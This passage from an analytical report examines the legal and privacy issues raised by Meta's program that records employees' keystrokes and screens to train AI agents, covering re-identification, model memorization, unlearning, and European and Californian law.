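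AI is making such searches easier, a point also made in the draft guidelines. In February 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that language models could match people's pseudonymous online writing to their other profiles. Their best method found up to 68% of the correct matches, with 90% of the matches it named being correct. The older methods they tested found almost none at that level of accuracy. Someone with access to Meta's internal systems would have better material to compare than the open web provides.

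Meta could make this much harder by cutting the recordings into clips of, say, one minute and giving each clip a new code. A colleague who recognized the dentist message would then learn only what the recruiter did in that minute. But such short clips may not be enough to train an agent to complete a task lasting an hour. Meta has not said how it dissociated the data or whether it split the recordings in this way.

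### Typing rhythm and mouse movement

Even a log with no readable text can identify people, because people differ in how long they hold each key and how quickly they move to the next. A program can learn to turn these timings into a set of numbers that is similar each time the same person types.

*KVC-onGoing*, a 2025 paper by Giuseppe Stragapede and colleagues, compared such programs on roughly tweet-length typing samples from more than 185,000 people. On desktop keyboards, the best program had an equal error rate of 3.33%, meaning that at one setting it wrongly accepted 3.33% of strangers and wrongly rejected the right person 3.33% of the time. At a stricter setting, where it accepted 1% of strangers, it rejected the right person about 12% of the time.

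With these figures, one short message would not identify the recruiter among 50,000 employees, because about 500 others would also match. But among the 40 recruiters who use the candidate table, fewer than one other person would match on average, and the program would recognize her about 88% of the time. This assumes that Meta has another sample of her typing under her own name, and that the 40 recruiters type no more alike than people in general. Two months of typing would give the program far more data than a tweet.

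The evidence on mouse movement is older and comes from smaller groups. In 2011 Nan Zheng, Aaron Paloski and Haining Wang reported an equal error rate of 1.3% after only 20 clicks, in tests centered on 30 people. Zach Jorgensen and Ting Yu warned the same year that researchers doing such studies can mistake differences between computers for differences between people. That is a serious problem for a login system, but it would not protect the anonymity of Meta's employees, because each has their own work laptop and a program that recognizes the laptop has also identified its user.

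In 2019 the California Legislature's *CA AB874* defined biometric information to include behavioral characteristics that can establish a person's identity, and it gives keystroke rhythms as an example. The current definition covers only characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, to identify people. Meta could argue that it never intended to identify anyone by their keystroke rhythms, so they are not biometric information. They could still be personal information if someone could reasonably link them to the recruiter.

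Meta could remove most of the risk from recorded typing by discarding the precise timings. An agent has to learn which keys to press, but it has little need for data on how many milliseconds an employee held each one.

### Removing names from the text

The text is harder to clean. Automatic redaction programs try to find and mask names, phone numbers and similar details. The best results come from medical notes, because hospitals have used these programs on them for years. In 2017 Franck Dernoncourt and colleagues reported that their program found 97.4% of the identifying words in a standard set of patient records. At that rate, a dataset with a million identifying words would still contain 26,000 of them after redaction.

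Anonymization programs do worse on text they were not built for. In 2022, Ildikó Pilán and colleagues tested several on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, in its standard configuration masked roughly 70% of what human annotators had marked, while a model trained on the court's judgments masked about 92%.

Office recordings are probably harder to make anonymous than either kind of document. The program may not recognize the nicknames people use in chats. A keystroke log also includes typing errors and deletions, so the program may miss a surname that was misspelled and then corrected. In a snapshot, the program has to read text before it can mask it, and it may fail if the window is small or half-hidden.

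Redaction also leaves the rest of the sentence in place. If the program masks the candidate's name and number, the recording still shows that someone who applied for a data center job is having an operation on Thursday. The summaries that Meta announced in June could avoid this problem, but they would leave out much of what makes the recording useful for training.

### What a trained model may keep

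A model trained on the recordings might keep parts of them even after Meta deleted the tables. Language models mostly learn general patterns, but they also memorize some passages word for word. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of memorized passages from OpenAI's GPT-2. Some contained names, phone numbers or email addresses that appeared in only one training document. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book.

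A novel that appears all over the web is an extreme case, since repetition makes memorization much more likely. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in 2022 that models produced a passage about a thousand times as often if it occurred ten times in the training data rather than once. The Dublin colleague wrote her message once, but if it stayed on the recruiter's screen for ten minutes, the recorder may have captured it in several snapshots, and Meta would have to remove the duplicates.

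The risk also depends on what the model learns to produce. A computer-use agent learns to predict actions, so Meta would be training it to reproduce what the recruiter typed, including "dentist, back by 3", but not the candidate's email, which was only on the screen. The email would be at greater risk if Meta also trained a language model on the text from the screens.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 treats a trained model as anonymous only if personal data about the people in its training data is very unlikely to be extracted directly from the model or revealed in response to queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Meta would therefore need to show the results of extraction attempts, and a statement that it had dissociated the training data would not be enough.

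Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken a more lenient view a few months earlier, arguing that large language models do not store personal data because they contain only statistical relationships between fragments of words. That describes how a model works, but a model can still recite a phone number. California has since taken the opposite view in a 2024 amendment to its privacy law, which specifies that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it.

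### Unlearning and orders to delete

The reliable way to remove someone's data from a model is to train it again without that data. Retraining a large model from the beginning is very expensive, but Meta might not have to. Developers usually teach a model to operate a computer after they have trained it on general text. If Meta kept a copy from before it added the recordings, it could repeat only the later stages, starting from that copy.

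Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a finished model behave as though it had never seen certain data, without retraining it. It can make a model stop giving an answer, but the information may still be there. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested this in a paper presented in 2025. They took models that had supposedly forgotten some material and stored their internal numbers less precisely, which developers routinely do to make models cheaper to run. Models that had also been tuned to stay useful retained on average 21% of the material before this step and 83% after it.

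Better unlearning methods may well follow, but to use them on the recruiter's data, Meta would first have to find that data, and it told employees that it could not. If that is true, Meta can remove her data only by removing everyone's.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB wrote that regulators may order a developer to erase a whole training dataset, or the model itself, if erasing only the unlawful part is impossible and the order is proportionate. In the United States, the FTC has required similar deletions in several settlements. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had built with its users' pictures.

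The FTC's 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, is closer to MCI. The FTC alleged that Ring let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and used them to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete the videos it had unlawfully reviewed, along with any models derived from them.

Both cases protected customers, and there is no known FTC order to delete a model trained on recordings of staff. But the agency has acted over employees' data before, in a 2009 settlement with the pharmacy chain CVS that covered the security of both staff and customer records. Politics may be a harder obstacle, since the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the FTC to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. If the FTC did order deletion, Meta could not object that the data was dissociated, because it could delete all the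 recordings and every model trained on them without finding the recruiter's.

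## European rulings on keystroke logging and reused staff data

Meta installed MCI only on American employees' laptops, and the usual explanation is that European law would have forbidden it in Europe. Platformer wrote in April that the only way to opt out was to move to Europe. Valerio De Stefano, a professor at York University in Toronto who studies comparative labor law, told Reuters that such monitoring would likely violate European law, including the GDPR. Reuters added that some countries, such as Italy, explicitly ban electronic tracking of productivity, and that German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

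Meta has not publicly explained why it left Europe out. It may have feared the law, or it may have started where most of its engineers work. The Italian and German examples also concern employers who monitor staff to evaluate them, which Meta promised not to do. No European court is known to have ruled on recording employees to train AI, so the legal explanation has to be tested against cases about other kinds of recording and reuse.

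### A keylogger at a German IT company

In April 2015 a German IT company emailed its staff that it would log and save all internet traffic, and asked anyone who disagreed to object, but nobody did. The company then installed a keylogger on a web developer's work computer, which recorded every key he pressed and took regular screenshots. Schreiner (2018), in *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit*, reports that the developer had programmed and played a science fiction game and handled email for his father's firm. He admitted to at most three hours on the game over several months and ten minutes a day on the email, all outside working time. The company concluded from the recordings that he had done much more, and dismissed him.

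The dismissed employee won in every court. On 27 July 2017 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, held that the company could not use the recordings as evidence (case 2 AZR 681/16). Without them it could not justify the dismissal, which was therefore invalid.

German law at the time allowed an employer to collect data about an employee if the employee consented, if the employment relationship made it necessary, or if the employer had a documented suspicion of a crime. The Bundesarbeitsgericht found no consent, because the email had not mentioned that the company would log every key and had played down the extent of the surveillance, and because failing to object to an announcement is not consent. The court also found that the logging was not necessary. It considered the logging as severe an intrusion as constant video surveillance, which an employer could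 justify only with concrete evidence of a crime or another serious breach of duty. The court wrote in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2017* (2017), that employers may not use keyloggers "ins Blaue hinein", roughly "as a shot in the dark".

MCI also combined keystrokes with screenshots, and Meta did not suspect the people it recorded of wrongdoing. Meta's notice was more open than the German company's because the April memos mentioned keystrokes. But the court treated the German logging as covert even though staff had received an email about monitoring. If MCI also copied clipboards and web addresses without Meta telling anyone, as one employee's log analysis suggested, a German court could treat that part of the recording as covert too.

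Meta's best reply is that it had a different purpose. The German company recorded the developer to check on him and then used the recordings against him, while Meta wanted examples for a model and said no human was looking. Requiring suspicion also makes little sense outside an investigation, since suspecting an employee could not make it necessary to collect training data. A court would probably have to weigh Meta's interest directly against the employees' privacy.

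Meta would probably still lose. The court compared the software to video surveillance because of how much it captured, and a keylogger captures a note like "dentist, back by 3" whatever the employer's purpose. Stopping misconduct is also closely tied to the job, so if it cannot justify logging everyone's keystrokes, building a product seems an even weaker justification.

The court suggested, however, that a company may save employees' browser history without prior suspicion, as long as it does not record what they read or write. It suggested that a company may also monitor staff openly, above all to prevent misconduct, if the monitoring follows general criteria and singles nobody out. So Reuters' summary of German law is about right for keystroke logging, although suspicion of a serious breach short of a crime can also justify it.

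Regulators took a similar line in June 2017. An opinion from the working party WP29 called it highly unlikely that an employer's legitimate interests could justify logging remote workers' keystrokes or mouse movements or capturing their screens, according to Bird & Bird's *Employee monitoring by keylogger software unlawful except in case of severe suspicions*. These are nearly the same inputs that MCI collects, including the cursor movements that seem the most harmless. The opinion is not binding, though, and it was about employers checking on people who work from home.

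Italian law is no longer as strict as the Reuters example suggests. Caterina Rucci, an Italian lawyer who commented on the German case in Schreiner's report, writes that Italy made remote monitoring of workers a crime in 1970, and that a Milan appeals court rejected a very similar system, called Super Scout, in 2005. A later reform lets employers use data from some work tools for any employment purpose, subject to data protection law. Rucci thought continuous monitoring of the websites employees visit would still be illegal.

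### Works councils and Article 88

In much of Europe, an employer also has to deal with a works council, which employees elect to represent them. Works councils are unusually strong in Germany, where section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' behavior or performance. German courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, so Meta's promise not to assess anyone would not have exempted the company. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides, made up of equal numbers from each side and an impartial chair. A works council can therefore delay a program like MCI and bargain over its terms, but may not be able to stop it permanently.

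French employers must inform and consult the works council before they introduce monitoring, but they do not need its agreement. In Austria, according to Birgit Vogt-Majarek's comment in the same report, monitoring that affects human dignity requires a works agreement or, where there is no council, each employee's consent. Monitoring that violates human dignity is illegal even if everyone agrees to it. Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters, gives employees no general right to block monitoring in this way. Platformer credits both "worker protections" and privacy law for keeping MCI out of Europe. The GDPR applies in both Germany and Ireland, but worker protections would have been a much bigger obstacle in Germany.

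Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt "more specific rules" on employees' data by law or through collective agreements, including works agreements. A works agreement might therefore also look like a way around the GDPR's ordinary tests. Any such specific rules must contain safeguards for employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights, with particular regard to transparency, transfers within a corporate group and monitoring systems at work, all of which would matter for MCI.

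Under Article 88 of the GDPR, Germany passed a provision that lets employers process staff data on the basis of collective agreements. According to CMS's *European Court of Justice*, German labor courts had largely allowed employers and works councils some flexibility in applying the GDPR. In a dispute over personnel software, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that courts cannot simply defer to an employer and works council's shared view that processing is necessary. Without that ruling, Meta could perhaps have negotiated an agreement on MCI in Germany and had a court accept both sides' view that the recording was necessary.

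### Real employee records in test software

In 2017 a corporate group based in Washington, D.C., planned to move all its companies to Workday, a cloud-based personnel system. One of them, a German maker of dental technology, kept its employees' records in SAP software. Between 24 April and 18 May the company copied records from it to the parent company's site on an American server so that the group could fill Workday with real data. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Vorlagebeschluss (EuGH) vom 22. September 2022* (2022), which referred the case to the Court of Justice, lists salaries, home addresses, dates of birth, marital status, and social security and tax numbers among the data.

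The company and its works council signed a provisional agreement on 3 July, after the copying. It allowed the company to transfer only basic details such as names, starting dates, places of work, and work phone numbers and email addresses. During the test, the company could not use Workday to assess, hire, dismiss or pay anyone. It needed the works council's agreement to use the data against employees in a labor court.

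The chair of the works council sued. He argued that the company did not need a second copy of his records because it still used SAP for its actual personnel work, and that invented data would have been enough for a test. The company had also copied data that the agreement did not list. He asked for €3,000 for the harm of not knowing who in the group could see his data or what they might do with it.

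In *MK v K GmbH*, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered the German court's questions about works agreements but did not decide whether the transfer was lawful. On the first question, it held on 19 December 2024 that data processing under such an agreement must meet the conditions in Article 88 and also comply with the GDPR's general principles, have a legal basis and respect the restrictions on sensitive data. Member states may adopt specific rules to protect employees, who are subordinate to their employer, and rules that let the employer avoid its other obligations would defeat that purpose.

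The German court had also asked whether judges should defer to an employer and a works council that agree the processing is necessary. The Court of Justice accepted that the two sides usually know the workplace well. But they might compromise for "economic or practical considerations" at the expense of employees' privacy, so national courts must be able to review the agreement in full and disregard any part that violates the GDPR. For example, if a works council accepted a recording program in return for a promise of no layoffs, that would not make the recording necessary, even if the deal was good for staff.

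On 8 May 2025 Germany's Bundesarbeitsgericht awarded the programmer €200 plus interest and dismissed the rest of his claim. The operative part of the judgment, *8 AZR 209/21*, requires him to pay fourteen fifteenths of the costs of both appeals and all the costs of the first trial. CMS's *EuGH* reports that the court found the processing had not been necessary and treated his loss of control over the data as the harm.

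By then he was complaining only about data the agreement did not cover, such as his salary and tax number. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the agreement met the GDPR's requirements, or whether the company could have tested the software with invented names. Bird & Bird's *Germany* notes that many had hoped for a fundamental ruling on works agreements.

### How close Workday is to MCI

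This case is the closest precedent for MCI because the company used real employees' data to get a system working rather than to manage those employees. The company sent the data to its American parent and promised not to use it for assessments. The court still found a violation and awarded damages, although no one is known to have misused the data. If Meta ran MCI in Europe, keeping its promise about performance reviews would not be a sufficient defence.

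The agreement's list also mattered, because the company lost over the items it had transferred without permission and the list made those easy to identify. MCI's list of apps and websites gave no such protection, because listing Gmail as a source does not limit what an email in Gmail may contain. Employees could enforce a list of permitted data, such as "menu choices in the calendar".

The comparison is weaker on necessity. Invented salaries work as well as real ones for testing personnel software. Staged behavior is a poorer substitute for real behavior, because nobody plans a mistake like the recruiter's overshoot in the dropdown menu. Meta would therefore have a better answer to the argument about dummy data than the dental company had, at least for recording how people move and click, though perhaps not for recording the messages on their screens.

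In other respects MCI goes further than the Workday test. The dental company copied records that it already held for good reason, while Meta created a new record of its employees' computer use. Workday was also meant to manage the same employees whose data the company had transferred. An agent trained on the recruiter's clicks might help manage Meta's employees too, but Meta might also sell it to other companies, which has little to do with her employment. A company can empty a test database when the test is over, but it cannot easily remove what a model has learned.

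The award would hardly deter Meta. If 5,000 employees each received €200, the total would be €1 million. A fine or an order to stop recording would be a larger deterrent.

### Screenshots at a French real estate company

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 on the same day that the Court of Justice ruled on works agreements. The company had installed software on some employees' computers to monitor their remote work. The software counted employees as inactive if they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). PILA's *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025) reports that the software also tracked the websites and programs they used and took regular screenshots.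 Two cameras in the office continuously recorded picture and sound, including in a break area.

The company said the measures had lasted only 11 weeks and that it had told employees about the software orally, according to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) reports that the CNIL found the company had used the software from September 2021 to October 2022. Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, lists the case under GDPR articles covering excessive data collection, the lack of a legal basis, inadequate information and security, and the duty to assess risks in advance.

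The CNIL objected to measuring inactivity partly because people also work without using their keyboards, in meetings and on the phone. That objection has little bearing on MCI, since Meta did not say it was measuring working time. The CNIL's objection to the screenshots applies much more directly, because they could capture personal emails, chats and passwords whether the employer wants to monitor its staff or train a model.

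The French company monitored only some of its employees, and it did so to check whether they were working, a more ordinary purpose for an employer than training AI. Its failure to inform them properly was a separate violation, so the other violations would have remained even with better notice. Meta informed its American staff in writing and said it had completed a privacy review, so it might have done better than the French company on those points. It would probably have done worse on security, given what happened in June.

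The company was small, so the fine is a poor guide to what Meta would face. Arthur Cox notes that the CNIL had earlier fined Amazon €32 million over its system for monitoring employees' activity and performance. A regulator in another country could weigh the same facts differently, but the GDPR articles behind the decision apply throughout the EU.

### What would have to change

The usual explanation is largely right about MCI as Meta ran it in April. A European version would have logged everything employees typed and taken screenshots of their inboxes, without any suspicion of wrongdoing or a way to refuse. The German court and the French regulator both rejected that kind of capture, even though the employers in those cases had more conventional reasons than Meta. An incomplete notice would have further weakened Meta's legal position, and in Germany Meta would also have needed the works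 council's agreement or a decision by the conciliation board.

None of these decisions forbids all recording of employees for AI training, so the explanation goes too far if it means that European law does. Employees could not fully opt out by moving to Europe, since MCI captured messages that European employees sent to American colleagues.

Suppose the recruiter works in Hamburg and Meta negotiates a narrower program with the works council there. The agreement covers two internal tools, the candidate table and the calendar. The recorder saves clicks, menu choices and keyboard shortcuts, discards typed text, and blanks out names and messages before storing a picture. It stays off until she turns it on. The agreement sets a deadline for Meta to delete the recordings and, like the dental company's agreement, bars Meta from using them in any dispute with an employee. This bar gives her more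 protection than a promise in a memo would.

A program like this could probably pass a court's review because it is not secret, it captures far less than a keylogger, and Meta could explain why it needs data on real behavior. The works council's approval would not bind a judge, but it would be some evidence that the terms were fair and that employees could refuse without repercussions. According to Schreiner, the German court hinted that even consent would not have justified the web developer's keylogger, so the limits on what the recorder saves may matter as much as the right to decline.

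A compulsory version of the same program is a closer call, because Meta would have to show that volunteers could not provide enough examples.

Meta's models would also learn much less from the narrower program. It might be enough to train them to use dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, but an agent meant to do most of the recruiter's work would probably also need to be trained on the messages she answers.

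## American privacy law and recorded employees

The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa said that federal law sets no limit on worker surveillance and that state laws, at most, require employers to notify workers. She also told Reuters that logging keystrokes subjects office workers to a degree of real-time surveillance that only delivery drivers and gig workers had experienced before.

Ajunwa calls what Meta wanted from the recordings "captured capital", according to Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*. The term means data that firms take from workers involuntarily or coercively and use to automate their workplaces. If her summary of the law is right, an American employer may take this data as long as it tells people.

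Her summary is nearly right about federal law. The Wiretap Act restricts the interception of messages, and disability law restricts an employer's medical questions, but no federal statute deals with recording people's computer use to train AI. Her summary of state law fits New York, Connecticut and Delaware well, but it understates the law in California, where Meta is based.

### Notice in New York, Connecticut and Delaware

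Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use to give employees written notice when hiring them. The notice must warn that monitoring may happen at any time and by any lawful means. Employees must acknowledge the notice in writing or electronically, and the employer must also post it where employees can see it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $500 for a first offense, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each one after that.

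Connecticut's 1998 law is slightly more demanding because the employer must give prior written notice of the types of monitoring it may use and also post that notice. The maximum fines are the same as in New York. The law covers only information collected on the employer's premises, so it may not cover a laptop used at home. Delaware lets employers either give notice on each day that an employee uses the company's email or internet access or give a single notice that the employee acknowledges. The penalty is $100 per violation.

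None of the three laws requires an employer to explain why it is monitoring people or how long it will keep the data, and none gives employees a right to object. If Meta hired someone in New York in 2023 and had them sign a standard monitoring notice then, it had probably given them everything the state's law required, three years before MCI existed.

Connecticut's law could be a little harder for Meta to comply with, because it requires employers to tell employees which types of monitoring they may use. If the tool copied clipboards and Meta's notice did not mention it, an employee in a Connecticut office could complain that the notice was incomplete. But the fine for a first offense is at most $500.

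### What California adds

California goes further because the CCPA has treated employees as consumers since January 2023. California is the only state whose privacy law does so, according to Fox Rothschild's *Employee Privacy Rights Under CCPA* (2026). The recruiter in the earlier example therefore has rights that a colleague with the same job in New York lacks.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require an employer to give notice at or before the point of collection. The notice must list the categories of data, the purposes, whether the company sells the data and how long it will keep each category. A company may not collect data without giving this notice, and it may not collect categories that the notice leaves out.

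Meta's April memos covered the main categories of data and the purpose of collecting them. Press reports of the memos do not mention how long Meta would keep the recordings, though a separate privacy notice for staff may have specified this. The CCPA's own categories are broad, and one of them, electronic network activity, could plausibly include web addresses. But the notice must describe each category in a way that gives people a meaningful understanding of what the company collects. The clipboard is again the weak point, because few people would guess from "keystrokes" that a tool also saves the text they copy.

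People outside Meta may not be entitled to this notice. A company has no duty to notify someone if it neither collects data directly from them nor sells it. Meta could argue that it got the candidate's words from the recruiter's screen, not directly from him. That argument is stronger in the case of the husband who wrote to his wife's personal account, because the candidate sent his email to a Meta recruiter.

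Employees can also ask what data a company holds about them, and ask it to correct or delete that data. The right to correct is of little use here, because a recording that shows a typing error is still accurate. Employees also have a right to limit the use of their sensitive data, which includes social security numbers, immigration status, union membership, and the contents of emails and text messages unless the company is the intended recipient. The *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative* relies on all of these rights, but describes the right to limit too broadly, as applying to personal data. The right would cover test results that the husband sends to his wife's Gmail account, but probably not the candidate's email to the recruiter, because the candidate was in effect writing to Meta.

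The right to limit also has an exemption that Meta could probably use. It covers companies that process sensitive data without the purpose of inferring characteristics about anyone and say so in their privacy policies. Training an agent on where people click is not meant to infer anyone's religion.

The CCPA gives employees no general right to refuse. They can opt out if a company sells their data or shares it for targeted advertising, but Meta was using its own recordings to train its own models. OnLabor's *Training Your Replacement One Keystroke at a Time* points out that refusing is risky for an individual American worker, because most workers can be dismissed at will and the employer may present the refusal as insubordination. Ajunwa's summary therefore holds even in California on the right to refuse, the issue that mattered most to many of the petitioners.

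### When California requires consent

One rule in the CCPA regulations could have required Meta to get employees' consent. A company's collection and use of personal data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. If that purpose is neither what people could reasonably expect nor otherwise compatible with the context of collection, the company must get their consent and let them withdraw it at any time. The CCPA defines consent in nearly the same words as the GDPR, including "freely given", so a compulsory program could not meet the definition.

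The clarity of a company's disclosures is only one of five factors in judging what people reasonably expect. The others are its relationship with them, the type and amount of data, how the company obtained it, and how apparent it was that outside firms were involved. Meta would argue that employees expected the recording because it had told them about it, and they did understand the purpose well enough to organize against it. But if an announcement were enough to create a reasonable expectation, this rule would add almost nothing to the duty to give notice.

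The California Privacy Protection Agency says, for example, that there is only a weak link between collecting data to provide cloud storage and using it to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. The link seems about as weak when Meta records an email about an interview and uses it to train an agent for sale to other companies. The link is stronger for clicks in Meta's internal software if the agent will work in that software too.

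The recording must also stay close to the minimum its purpose requires. Bosworth later acknowledged that MCI had been collecting too much similar data, which makes it harder for Meta to show that it met this rule. The regulations list encryption and automatic deletion as safeguards that can help a company's case. One employee said the tool did not encrypt its data, but that account is disputed.

Meta therefore has a fairly good case for recording menu choices without consent and a poor one for recording the contents of Gmail, though there is little precedent for either. In May 2026 California's attorney general announced a proposed $12.75 million settlement with a connected vehicle services provider. The law firm Pillsbury describes the case as the state's first on data minimization, but it did not involve an employer monitoring its staff.

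### Whether Meta had to assess the risks

Since 1 January 2026, California's regulations have also required companies to assess the privacy risks before they start certain kinds of processing. There are six triggers:

| Trigger | Whether MCI meets it |
|---|---|
| Selling personal data or sharing it for advertising | No sign of it |
| Processing sensitive personal data | Very probably |
| Using automated technology for a significant decision, such as hiring or dismissal | No, if Meta kept its promise |
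| Inferring an employee's ability, performance, behavior or similar traits from systematic observation | Arguable, but probably not |
| Inferring such traits from someone's presence in a sensitive place, such as a clinic or union office | No |
| Training technology to make significant decisions, verify identity, or identify or profile people by their bodies | Not as Meta described the program |

The second trigger is the clearest. It exempts employers that use sensitive data only for specific tasks such as payroll, benefits and checking the right to work, but any other processing of that data counts. It does not exempt companies that did not want the data or do not draw inferences from it. Meta would have to show that its filters kept all sensitive data out of a tool that covered Gmail.

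The fourth trigger is harder to apply because it refers to the behavior of a particular person. MCI observed employees continuously, and a model trained by imitation learns to predict what a person would do next, which could literally be called extrapolating behavior. But Meta wanted to know what a competent recruiter does with a table of candidates and had no evident interest in any individual recruiter. Lawyers also seem to read the clause as being about profiling, and Workplace Privacy Report's *Understanding CCPA's New Risk Assessment Requirements* (2025) summarizes it that way. The trigger would fit better if Meta trained an agent to imitate one particular engineer.

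An earlier draft of the sixth trigger would very likely have covered MCI because it extended to training generative models. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed that language and added a test of the company's intent, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Meta could still meet the current version if it plans to let customers use its agents to make decisions such as rejecting job applicants without human involvement. Bosworth's plan had people directing and reviewing the agents, but that would keep the agents outside the definition only if the reviewers understood the output, checked it and had the authority to change the decision.

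The dropped language makes little difference for MCI as it ran, because the sensitive data was probably enough to require an assessment. But a more careful recorder that saved only menu choices and no text would have needed an assessment under the draft and may not need one now.

If the second trigger applies, Meta had to finish its assessment before the recording began in April. The end-of-2027 deadline covers only processing that was already under way when the rules took effect. The assessment must describe the purpose specifically, and under the regulations "to improve our services" is too generic. "Training AI models" seems only slightly better, but "teaching a model to use dropdown menus" would probably pass. A company must also update its assessment within 45 days if the risks materially change. Under the regulations, numerous complaints from the people affected may count as such a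 change, and the petition against MCI seems to qualify.

Meta may have done all of this. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* quotes the June memo's statement that MCI's privacy protections "went through several layers of risk review". The petitioners complained that nobody had shown them a completed review, but the regulations do not entitle employees to see one. Meta can also consult the people it records, but it does not have to.

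The state can see more, because the California Privacy Protection Agency and the attorney general can demand a company's assessment report at any time, and the company then has 30 days to hand it over. Unless they ask, they will receive very little for now, since companies have until April 2028 to submit an attestation and a summary for assessments carried out in 2026, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

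From 1 January 2027, separate rules on automated decisions will require companies to notify people, explain the technology and usually offer an opt-out when software makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement. MCI records employees but makes no decisions about them, so these rules would not apply to MCI itself. They could apply if Meta fed the recordings into software that selected people for dismissal. Even then, Meta would not have to offer an opt-out if employees could appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision.

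### The recruiter asks for her recordings

Suppose that on 1 July 2026 the recruiter asks Meta for a copy of everything MCI recorded about her in May, and then asks it to delete the recordings. Meta has 45 days to answer and can take another 45 if it tells her why. It should be able to verify her identity easily, because she can send the request from her work account.

Meta told its staff that it could not look up an individual's data. The recordings were probably not deidentified in the legal sense. If they were, Meta would not have to fulfill an employee's request for her data. Meta could also argue that the CCPA does not require a company to relink data that it does not ordinarily keep in identifiable form. This is its best argument, but it is weak if the recordings still contain the employee's messages and the addresses of pages she uses.

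Meta might instead claim that the search would take disproportionate effort. The regulations allow this when the burden on the company significantly outweighs the likely effect on the person. Their example is data that is hard to search, kept only for legal reasons and never used commercially, whereas Meta made its recordings for a commercial purpose. A company also cannot make this claim if it never set up adequate procedures for answering requests, so Meta would gain little by building a system with no way to look people up.

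Meta could leave some information out of the recruiter's copy. Her rights must not harm those of other people, so Meta could remove information about the candidate's operation and the Dublin colleague's hospital scan. It must not send her passwords or social security numbers, although it has to tell her that it holds them. It might also withhold documents she wrote for work. The employment law firm Littler says it is unclear whether the right to specific pieces of personal information covers employees' work product. It would be difficult to describe the record of her cursor movements, or the text "dentist, back by 3", as work product.

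In practice, the recruiter might have to persist. Researchers working with the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy (2024) sent access requests to Meta, OpenAI, Google and four other companies, asking for any data about themselves used to train AI models. They told the regulator they had run into difficulties. The recruiter's request is simpler in one respect, because she can name the program, the laptop and the month.

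Deletion is less certain. The right covers data that Meta collected from her, which includes what she typed but probably not the candidate's email. Meta may also keep data that it reasonably needs for one of several listed purposes, including purely internal uses that match what she would expect from her relationship with the company and fit the context in which she provided the data. Meta would say that training its own models is an internal use and that she knew about it. She could answer that she expected her employer to use her messages to arrange interviews, and that offering a model to customers is not a purely internal use. Her argument seems stronger for the messages than for the clicks, and it would be stronger still if Meta sold the agent.

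Meta could also have a legal duty to keep the recordings if they might be evidence in a lawsuit. Deleting them could then get the company into more trouble than refusing an employee's deletion request. If Meta had already trained a model on the recordings, the CCPA would apply to the model only if it could output her personal data, which she has no way to test.

The employee would therefore have a good claim to an edited copy of the recordings and perhaps a 50% chance of getting her own typing deleted. No court is known to have decided such a request.

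### Who can enforce these rights

The recruiter cannot sue Meta under the CCPA for refusing, because the right to sue covers only certain data breaches. She can file a sworn complaint with the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), which must tell her what it decides to do. CalPrivacy and the attorney general can seek up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if it was intentional. If each recorded employee counted as one violation, the maximum for 10,000 employees would be about $27 million, or about $80 million if the violations were intentional.

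Neither the California attorney general nor CalPrivacy has a long record of enforcing privacy law against employers. In July 2023, the attorney general wrote to large companies to ask how they were handling the data of employees and job applicants. CalPrivacy later fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly because its notices failed to tell job applicants their rights, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. But the agency has focused almost entirely on consumers, according to Littler, another law firm.

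That may be changing. In April 2026, the month MCI began, CalPrivacy asked the public how to make privacy notices and rights work better for employees. On 21 July it began its first formal audit, which will examine whether gig economy platforms honor the privacy rights of their customers and workers (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026). According to Ajunwa, gig workers were among those who experienced close surveillance before office staff did. CalPrivacy plans more audits, and Littler thinks regulators may scrutinize other California employers too.

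No American regulator is publicly known to have acted over MCI, though one could be investigating without having announced it. An easy first step for CalPrivacy would be to ask Meta for its risk assessment.

### A claim under the state constitution

Employees can themselves sue for invasion of privacy under California's constitution. Voters added privacy to its list of inalienable rights in 1972, after a campaign that warned about businesses stockpiling unnecessary information and reusing it for other purposes. Unlike the federal constitution's privacy protections, the right applies to private companies as well as the government.

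The California Supreme Court set out the test in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994), a case about drug tests for college athletes. The plaintiff must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion of that interest. The defendant can still win if it had a good enough reason, though the plaintiff may reply that a less intrusive method would have worked. The athletes lost, partly because they had advance notice and because competitive sport already involves close monitoring of their bodies.

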